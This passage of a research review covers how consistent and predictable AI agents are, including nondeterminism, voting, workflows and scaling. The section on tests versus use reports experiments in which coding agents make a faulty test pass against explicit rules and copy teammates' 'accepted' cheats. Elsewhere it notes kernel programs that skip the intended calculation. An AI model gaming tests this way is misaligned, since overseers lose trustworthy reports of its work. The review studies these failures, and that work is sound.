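In the fall 2026 figures, models' guessing rates ran from 4% to 59%, even though their developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, so scoring rules alone cannot determine the rate. Developers can evidently reduce guessing without giving up knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, and its accuracy was slightly higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more. These results do not refute Kalai and colleagues, who could answer that the incentives still mostly favor guessing. Even in the overall index that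 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the total and not guessing for 5%.

### Forecasts from outside the agent

An operator can get a forecast from another company's model instead of the one doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on finished code changes. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 percentage points higher than those of other models, while Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Ratings were overconfident for every pairing of rating model and coding model. Agreement between models was also a poor guide to accuracy. Before the work began, all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

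Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted an agent's success from its model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). One method tracks how the activations change over a run, and the other uses the activations at the moments when the agent chooses an action. On command-line, database and Python tasks, both predicted success better than methods that rely on the model's output, without extra runs or changes to the prompt. The three models tested were small, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. An airline that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see its activations, so it would depend on the provider to supply such a monitor.

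Without that access, the airline can still learn from a model's record. It can train a second model on questions that the first got right or wrong, and have it forecast the result on new questions, or it can match the demands of a task to a profile of the model's abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the two approaches in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rated questions on 18 scales for demands such as knowledge and reasoning, and made ability profiles for 15 language models. Forecasts from the demand ratings beat those from a language model trained to predict the results, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

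For a refund agent, the ratings might cover how many policy clauses a task involves or how much arithmetic it needs. Such a profile could predict Agent A's trouble with partly used tickets, but not Agent B's random failures. The accuracy of forecasts made from outside therefore depends on how much failures cluster, and the repeated runs of coding agents suggest that many do.

People often decide what to delegate from a few impressions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people who had seen a model get something right or wrong generalised to other questions. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not always match their expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give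 them, because a good answer to one question had made people trust the model on others.

That expectation usually holds for human colleagues, but Kelly and colleagues' results on easy questions show that it fails for models. A 2024 study of larger models, also led by Zhou, found errors even on tasks that people consider easy. Both these forecasting studies used single questions. During an agent's run, people have more chances to notice trouble, but there are also more points at which their expectations can be wrong.

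### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Any forecast from test results relies on the assumption that the agent will behave in use as it did in the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how quickly that assumption can fail when agents work together. The 17 experiments used programming problems in which one test checks for a wrong value, so correct code always fails it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and report any problem it could not solve. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

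Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" according to the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

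A smaller change also affected how often agents cheated. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated without it. A tester who left the sentence out would have greatly underestimated how often the same model cheats in a system that includes it.

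Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited the label in their written reasoning. But a cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, which would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, but 82% of agents cheated when it came afterwards.

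Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These experiments test whether a rate observed in one setting holds in another, not whether an agent can identify its own failures. An agent could be well calibrated about whether it will pass tests and still start cheating when its surroundings change. The settings were also artificial. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem was impossible to solve honestly, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in real work.

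A cheat on one problem also did not reliably predict a cheat on the next. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty file, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where a planted cheat had spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

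## Experiments on making agents more consistent

An airline that cannot predict its agent's mistakes can still try to make the agent more consistent. Each method removes a different cause of variation, the most basic of which is the arithmetic inside the model.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses the token with the highest score, identical requests often get different answers. This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps about 16 significant digits calculates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because adding 0.1 to so large a number changes nothing, but it calculates 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1.

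The order of addition usually changes because of server load. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels (the small programs that run on the graphics chip) add numbers in whichever way is fastest for that size of batch. Many engineers had assumed that the order changes because the chip's processors finish their work unpredictably. But a chip repeats the same matrix multiplication with exactly the same result every time, as Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab pointed out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

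*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in the batch, two processors share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive, there is enough work for both processors without splitting any sum, so one of them adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two results may differ in the last digits. That rarely matters, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and every later token depends on that choice.

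Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with batch-invariant kernels, compared with 26 seconds without them.

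Operators who cannot change the kernels can lower the temperature, with mixed results. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran each combination of model, reasoning method and task 30 times. In the combinations they tested at several temperatures, scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Clearer prompts and better software for extracting answers raised average scores but did not reduce the variation. Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that random word choice is not the main cause of the variation. Some of the variation at temperature zero may come from server load, since commercial services rarely guarantee determinism even at that setting.

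*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested two open models by having them repeatedly write medical orders for the same patients. Across 50 groups of runs, both models' orders varied significantly less at a lower temperature.

### Making repeatability cheaper

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted batch-invariant kernels within weeks. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on bulk workloads. The mode slows down every request in the batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In a test with 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

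Their alternative has the server generate text in the usual fast way and then check it. Every few dozen tokens, the server recalculates the recent ones in a group of fixed size, so that it always adds numbers in the same order. It keeps the tokens that match, discards everything after the first mismatch, and continues from there. Users see only checked tokens. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens a second. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it had to regenerate at most 11% of the tokens on any workload.

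Zhao and colleagues avoid the check by fixing the batch size. Their server processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in a batch that always has 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. It handled 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. The dummy tokens waste computation when few people use the server, so the method suits a developer running thousands of tests better than an airline's chat service at night.

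All these guarantees are narrow. *Vosti* (2026) warns that consistent kernels do not help if the surrounding software, which schedules requests and stores earlier results, gives them different input. Some models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and according to *DiFR* (2025) the choice of parts can depend on other users' requests. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes of hardware, kernel version or number format. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different generations of chip use different kernels and even round differently within a single operation. An airline that rents its model would also need the provider to offer a deterministic mode.

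### What repeatability is worth

Suppose the airline makes Agent B fully deterministic. It still gets about 10% of requests wrong, but now each exact request either always succeeds or always fails. Its pass^8 for identical requests rises from 0.43 to 0.90, although no more customers get the right answer the first time. Engineers can replay a failed request to look for the cause, but customers can no longer get a right answer by repeating it.

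The repeatability applies only to the exact wording of a request. A reworded request is a new input, so the model performs different calculations and may reach a different verdict. An agent's input also includes whatever its tools return, so one new fare in a flight search may change the rest of the run. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) warns that a temperature of zero does not guarantee that a deployed agent will take the same path twice.

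*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that strict determinism does harm. A model that always takes its first choice misses solutions it would find by trying several paths, and tests in that mode can miss rare but dangerous answers. The argument about tests applies to any airline that tests its agent deterministically and then lets its answers vary in use. It is weaker if the agent runs the same way in testing and in use.

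### A million steps without an error

Voting is meant to outvote wrong answers, not to make individual answers vary less. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

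The system used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each vote on each move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The prompt left out the rest of the run's history, so earlier reasoning could not mislead the model.

The system asked for at least three answers per move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of every rival. After a 2–1 split, it kept asking. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers happen to agree with one another, an answer that must lead by k votes is right with probability

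p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the team measured, the chance of finishing a million moves without an error is practically zero if there is no voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

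This calculation assumes independent errors. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two sets of answers had no mistakes in common, which rules out heavy overlap but not slight overlap. To reduce any overlap, the system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format instead of repairing them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding overlong and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

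The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each move has one right answer under the given strategy, so the software can count votes by matching answers exactly. The position on the pegs contains everything the next call needs. The moves are also much alike, and the team could check a sample against the known solution to choose a model and a voting margin before paying for the full run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model could carry out instructions, not devise the plan, and they leave open how many important tasks can be divided this way.

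Refund decisions are harder to divide, and voting makes them less accurate if the model usually misreads an ambiguous fare rule. An agent must also finish voting before it acts, since later votes can't reverse a payment.

According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

### Training a model to agree with itself

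A developer can also train the model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question, which deterministic inference cannot achieve. Three recent methods adapt group relative policy optimization, a technique in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and is trained to make those that score above the group's average more likely.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this to models that answer questions from documents. The training software rewords each question in several ways, collects several answers to each version, and rewards each answer for the words it shares with answers to the other versions. Suppose four of the five answers to one version say that a ticket is refundable, as do 80% of the answers to the other versions. If a matching answer counts as 1 and a different one as 0, the four score 0.8 each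 and the fifth scores 0.2. The software then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the four a weight of +0.5 each and the fifth −2. Training with these weights makes the model more likely to answer "refundable".

If the ticket is not refundable, training on the same calculation makes the model give the wrong answer more consistently. Rewarding agreement alone should therefore raise accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is right and lower it on other questions, much as voting does. Developers can add a reward for correct answers, but only on questions with known answers.

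*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) combines a reward for helpfulness with a penalty when answers to equivalent prompts contain different amounts of information. It measures information by entropy, which reflects how varied the text is, not what it claims. A detailed reply that approves a refund and another that refuses it could score equally well, so the method doesn't target the consistency an airline needs most, which is making the same decision in equivalent cases.

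*The Art of Interrogation* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question with its answer to an altered version, then rewards each answer based on whether the two are consistent. According to the paper's title, consistency "amplifies factuality" in spatial reasoning. This is plausible because the answer to an altered spatial question often follows logically from the answer to the original, so contradictions expose mistakes. Questions about fare rules have fewer of these logical connections.

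These methods train models to answer questions, not to choose tools or carry out long tasks. An agent that plans its own searches may still retrieve different documents on each run, even if its model was trained to write consistent answers.

### Fixing the workflow in code

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a deployed assistant that uses product documentation to answer questions and decides for itself what to search for. They asked it each of 739 questions ten times. It found the correct page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%. About a quarter of all pairs of answers to the same question differed in substance.

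Gupta and colleagues then traced each of these 8,092 pairs back to the first step at which the runs differed. Differences in searching accounted for 43.9%, and the largest single cause, at 20.1%, was the number of searches the agent launched at the start. Only 18% of the pairs had the same searches and differed in just the final text, although 185 of those contradicted each other outright. The percentages depend on the thresholds the researchers chose for calling two steps different.

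A developer could set a fixed number of searches in code. Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar but have not tested it. They compared the agent with a simpler version that searches once and then answers, and both found the correct page in about 62% of runs. According to a model used as a judge, the documents supported 95.7% of the simpler version's claims and 82.9% of the agent's, but the agent's answers were more complete (97.0% versus 74.4%).

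Fixed workflows apply the same idea to a whole task. Ordinary code sets the steps and their order, and the model only does the work within each step. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes a workflow in which two runs on the same software follow the same sequence and differ only in individual model calls. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an early system called Agentless, whose three fixed stages (find the bug, repair it, check the repair) worked better than letting an agent plan.

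Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, had three models translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. They kept the models, prompts and tools the same and changed only whether a deterministic program or the model controlled the steps.

| Model | Who controls the steps | Average accuracy | Runs that passed every test | Accuracy at the 5th percentile |
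|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% |

Lwin and Kumar emphasise that fixed code gave better results in the worst runs and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens per successful translation. But the worst runs improved by at most one percentage point, while the share of fully correct translations fell by 1.6 to 3.4 points. The averages imply that a failed translation still passed about 65% to 70% of its tests under fixed code, compared with 43% to 56% when the model was in control. Fixed code therefore produced more failures but less severe ones, which might suit a company that repairs failed translations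 by hand but would not suit one that throws them away.

*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on tasks for which an expert had already written the procedure. In one example, a patient qualifies for complex care if the risk score is high *or* the patient has recently needed acute treatment. An agent that reads the procedure as text may mistake "or" for "and", or rely on the wrong part of a long medical record. Their software has a model rewrite the text as a series of small steps, each listing the information it may read and must produce. Explicit conditions determine which step comes next.

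On 488 problems from 11 workflows, this translation raised the share solved by 28 percentage points compared with giving the agent the original text. Consistency rose by 56 points between repeated runs and by 32 points between different models. Splitting the text into steps may not be enough, because one step can still contain the confusing condition. The translation can also introduce errors, and performance was 16 points lower without a stage that compares the new workflow with the original.

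A fixed plan does badly when later steps depend on what earlier ones reveal. In *AgentOrch* (2026), models that had to plan a whole workflow in advance got 18.8% of short workflows right and 8.3% of long ones. When they could choose each action after seeing the previous result, they got 45% to 47% right at every length. Models rather than experts wrote these plans, so we can infer little from the comparison about a procedure that an airline has used for years. It does suggest that the airline should not ask a model to plan every step in advance for each unusual request.

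### Checking and undoing actions

Harness designers can also let the agent plan freely but restrict its actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) converts the written policies of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, into 45 formal rules for 43 tools. A model drafts the rules, people correct them, and software then checks each tool call against them. If one run proposes a $200 refund and another proposes $250, a rule that calculates the amount due can block the wrong one, however the agent arrived at it.

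A rule can also block the right action. *NOMOS* (2026) checks for this by replaying recorded runs and counting how many calls in successful runs the rules would have refused. No rule for the airline or retail tasks reached the 90% threshold at which the software raises a warning, but a rule could refuse most of the calls in successful runs and still fall below it. Some refusals may also be justified, because an agent can pass a task while breaking the policy.

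There is little evidence on how enforcing rules affects an agent's overall performance. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent's scores on 21 coding tasks improved when rules were enforced through the operating system and the agent was told why an action had been blocked. But a second agent wrote the rules and revised them 110 times during the work, so its advice may explain part of the gain. According to *Permission Denied* (2026), task success fell by several points in one earlier system that enforced a security policy, and token use rose to 2.8 times the original level, while another system largely kept its performance.

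Such checks cover only what the software can observe. Another 196 tasks in ActPlane's source benchmark had no rule that an operating system could enforce. A check on payments would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from misleading a customer, because the chatbot did so in words, without calling any payment tool.

Retries help with temporary faults, but they can be dangerous for actions that change something. If the bank pays a refund but the confirmation times out, an agent that tries again pays twice. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a ledger to prevent this. In a typical design, each refund has a unique key, and if a second request has the same key, the software returns the first result without paying again. Every tool also has a label showing whether it only reads data or can write or delete it, so the harness can treat a repeated lookup differently from a repeated deletion.

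A database transaction offers related protection by keeping the agent's changes provisional until a final check succeeds and restoring the earlier state if the check fails. This works for bookings in the airline's own system, but it can't undo an email or payment that has already been sent. The harness can require approval before sending those. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the software scans the code an agent has written, pauses if it contains a sensitive tool call, and continues only after approval, which an operator can also make automatic.

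The case for ledgers, transactions and approval rests mainly on long engineering practice, and these two works describe designs without measuring how much they help. There is at least good reason to expect approval to help. Whether an action needs approval depends on its type, not on the agent's confidence, so approval still works when the agent cannot tell its good decisions from its bad ones. Its value depends on whether the person approving notices the mistake.

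### Comparing the methods

| Method | Variation it removes | Variation it leaves | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic inference | Differences between runs with identical input | Effects of rewording and new tool results | Speed, and second attempts that might succeed |
| Voting on small steps | Occasional independent errors | Errors that most votes share | Tasks without small, comparable steps |
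| Training for agreement | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Differences in searches and actions | Variety, and some correct minority answers |
| Fixed workflow | Differences in the choice and order of steps | Differences within each step | Adapting the plan to surprises |
| Checks on tool calls | Actions that break a formal rule | Permitted but wrong actions, and false statements | Exceptions that the rules did not foresee |
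| Ledgers and transactions | Duplicate or half-finished changes | Wrong decisions carried out properly | Immediate final results |
| Approval | Mistakes that the reviewer notices | Mistakes that the reviewer misses | Speed and staff time |

Voting suits Agent B but not Agent A. Agent A needs a rule for partly used tickets, written into either the workflow or a check on payments. An airline could go further and have the model extract only the fare type, the dates and the flights already taken, then use ordinary code to calculate the refund. The wording of a request could still affect what the model extracts, but customers with the same extracted facts would always get the same refund. A person would have to handle any case the code does not cover.

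The largest measured gains in consistency did not require a better model. Xu and colleagues changed how the agent received its instructions. Meyerson and colleagues chose a small, cheap model over more capable ones because its errors were rare enough to be outvoted by correct answers. Both methods first required someone who knew the procedure well enough to divide it into steps.

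## Experiments on whether more capable models are more dependable

In the Princeton study, consistency barely improved as models became more accurate. Other researchers have compared weaker and stronger models on the same tasks, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that the errors stronger models still make are more erratic, while others found that most of the erratic behaviour disappears in stronger models.

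### An early warning

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. Models got more answers right as they grew and as developers trained them to follow instructions. But they still made mistakes on easy questions, so users could not safely rely on unchecked answers at any level of difficulty. The newer models also declined to answer much less often and instead gave plausible wrong answers. People asked to check these answers often accepted them.

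The most capable model in that comparison was GPT-4, and none of the models reasoned at length before answering. Even the best models made some mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the finding about easy questions still holds in a weaker form. The shift from declining to guessing was not inevitable, because some of the leading models that Artificial Analysis tested in late 2026 rarely guessed.

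### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose an airline owes a customer $200. One agent pays $250 on every run, and another pays $150 on half its runs and $250 on the other half. Every payment is off by $50, so both agents have an average squared error of 2,500. The first agent's error is all bias, because its average payment is $50 too high. The second agent's average payment is exactly right, so its error is all variance, or scatter around its own average.

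A third agent pays $200 half the time and $250 the other half. Its average payment of $225 is $25 too high, which gives a squared bias of 625. Each payment is $25 from that average, which gives a variance of 625. The two add up to its average squared error of 1,250. This always works:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how capable models fail. A model whose error is mostly bias does the same wrong thing each time, as it would if it were pursuing a goal its developers never intended. Failures that come mostly from variance look more like industrial accidents. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 for the agent that always pays $250 and 1 for the agent whose payments average $200.

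For tasks that are simply right or wrong, error-incoherence is the chance that a task which has just failed would succeed on another try. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and p is the chance of success, then the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. It is 0 for Agent A and 0.9 for Agent B.

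### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, answering questions about AI safety, and fixing bugs from SWE-bench. The team generally collected at least 30 samples per question, far more than most of the repeated-run experiments on agents. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of a project's automated tests each attempt passed, so an attempt could be partly right.

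They first sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them. In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions that took longer. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers then compared runs on the same question, splitting them at that question's median length. The longer and shorter runs were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer runs were substantially less consistent.

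Instructing a model to reason for longer, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of trouble than a cause of it. A run can become long because the model runs into difficulty and keeps changing its answer, whereas a larger reasoning budget gives it time to find and correct mistakes.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent than a small model's on easy questions, but about as consistent or less so on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate at all difficulty levels, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions and so made up a growing share of the remaining error.

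A synthetic experiment gave a similar result. The researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the target, but they reduced bias (systematic error) faster than variance (inconsistent error).

Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but did not change bias. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world often cannot do this, because it cannot reset its surroundings and try the same action again. They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove inconsistent errors.

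#### Objections to the study

Error-incoherence is a poor guide to whether an agent has become more dependable, so a user may have little reason to care about it. If Agent B improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, it makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The measure is useful for predicting what kind of failure remains, which was the researchers' purpose.

The evidence about capability is also limited. It comes mainly from one family of fairly small models, and Hägele and colleagues call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence. They did not compare successive generations of leading models. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt varied between samples, so the variance reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

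The tasks also gave models little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal consistently, because each had a clear target. Hägele and colleagues accept that bias could come to dominate if developers train models towards a badly chosen objective. A capable model would then do the wrong thing more and more reliably.

Results for whole tasks also look less erratic than the paper's title suggests. In Mehta's experiment with coding agents, 95 of GPT-5's 139 failed runs were on tasks it never solved. The other 44 were on tasks it solved at most four times in five, so its error-incoherence was at most about 0.25. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows a similar pattern for tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its error-incoherence was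 at most about 0.17. Both figures use all-or-nothing grading, unlike Hägele and colleagues' test-by-test scores for SWE-bench, but they fit the other evidence that many agent failures recur on the same tasks.

### A stronger model that varied much less

The best evidence that more capable models can also be more consistent comes from fault diagnosis. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records from 90 failures of online services built from many small programs, and asked which component caused each failure. They ran GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times on every case. The models wrote database queries in one harness and their own analysis code in the other, OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

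| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with database queries | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Average accuracy with Codex | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| Lowest and highest of three passes with Codex | 62% and 76% | 86.7% and 87.8% |
| Cases solved in some passes but not all | 32–36% | 7–8% |

The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, so most of Sol's advantage came from cases that Luna could already solve in some runs. In terms of Laban and colleagues' distinction between aptitude and unreliability, which Bi and colleagues adapted for three passes, the stronger model had slightly more aptitude and was much more reliable.

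Sol's errors were also more consistent than Luna's on Hägele and colleagues' relative measure. A case with one or two successes in three passes has a variance of 2/9. Combining this with the accuracies above gives an error-incoherence of about 0.23 to 0.26 for Luna and 0.10 to 0.14 for Sol. The choice between absolute and relative variance therefore cannot explain why this study and the Qwen3 experiment had different results on hard questions.

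More reasoning did not have the same effect as a better model. Raising the reasoning effort of Luna or Sol added only 2 to 4 points of accuracy and made them take 1.5 to 4 times as long. The agents made more queries but rarely drew better conclusions from them.

The result is large, but it comes from one kind of work and two models made by one company. Seven or eight per cent of 90 cases is only six or seven cases, and three passes can also miss occasional failures. Sol's first answer was wrong in 13% to 16% of attempts. Most of those failures recurred in all three passes, so rerunning the agent would seldom have exposed them.

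#### Better tools as a substitute for a better model

The same experiment complicates the case for fixed workflows. On average over three cheaper models, harnesses that let the model decide how to investigate were right 65% to 77% of the time. Five published agents with hand-written procedures were right 16% to 53% of the time. In one outage, a shop's cart service could not reach its inventory service, and the cart service's logs showed hundreds of refused connections. One of the published agents, whose procedure had no step for reading logs, identified the cart service as the cause.

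Xu and colleagues' workflows improved consistency on tasks for which an expert had already written a suitable procedure. In fault diagnosis, the next useful step depends on what the last one revealed. Handling a refund is more like following a written procedure, though handling an unusual complaint may be more like fault diagnosis. Bi and colleagues warn that they have not proved that the fixed steps caused the lower accuracy. Proving it would require testing the same agent with and without those steps.

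Engineering can also make up for a weaker model. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, asked agents to speed up 59 small programs for graphics chips. When GPT-5-mini wrote low-level code, its programs ran on average at 0.40 times the speed of a standard software library. When it used a compact language that hid the low-level details, they ran at 1.27 times the library's speed. Adding estimates of the fastest the hardware could run each program raised the average to 1.56, ahead of the larger GPT-5 without these aids.

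These gains are in average performance, so they show only that a harness can replace some capability. The agents' results also needed checking, because some programs ran fast by skipping the intended calculation. Counting those programs would have inflated the reported speed-ups by as much as 1.9 times.

### How difficulty and measurement change the answer

Much of the disagreement disappears if one follows a single request as an agent gets better at it.

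| Chance of success | Chance that two runs disagree | Princeton outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.996 | 0.999 |

As an agent improves at a task it almost always fails, its results become less consistent until it succeeds about half the time, and more consistent after that. Capable models will therefore look inconsistent on a benchmark full of tasks at the edge of their ability, and more consistent on an easier one. Luna had already solved about 85% of the fault-diagnosis cases at least once, so Sol's improvement was mostly in solving cases more reliably that Luna solved only some of the time. Hägele and colleagues' hardest questions left more room for models to go from almost always failing to sometimes succeeding.

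Error-incoherence rises with each row of the table, even across rows where runs increasingly agree. Someone who reads that a model's errors have become "more incoherent" might wrongly infer that its answers vary more.

An agent's accuracy limits how often two runs of the same request can disagree, with one succeeding and the other failing. Suppose Agents A and B are both 90% accurate. Agent A fails on the same 10% of requests every time, so its runs never disagree. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any request each time it runs, so two runs disagree 18% of the time, the maximum at that accuracy. A more accurate model usually has a lower maximum, but testers have to measure how far below it the model's actual disagreement rate is.

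### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons cover a longer period, and METR estimates each model's horizon at more than one success rate. If models became dependable more slowly than they became capable, the 80% horizon should fall further behind the 50% horizon over time.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
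| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | 10 to 12 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which gave them when METR released its report on GPT-5. Those for Opus 4.6 come from a METR (2026) note on its modelling assumptions. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. This comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks and corrected an error in its calculations between the two estimates.

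METR nevertheless describes the trends in the two horizons as "very similar", and the widening gap may largely result from how METR fits its curve. On that curve, a capable model almost never fails a very short task, but in practice models occasionally do. Fitting those failures makes the curve too shallow, which raises the estimate of the 50% horizon and lowers that of the 80% horizon.

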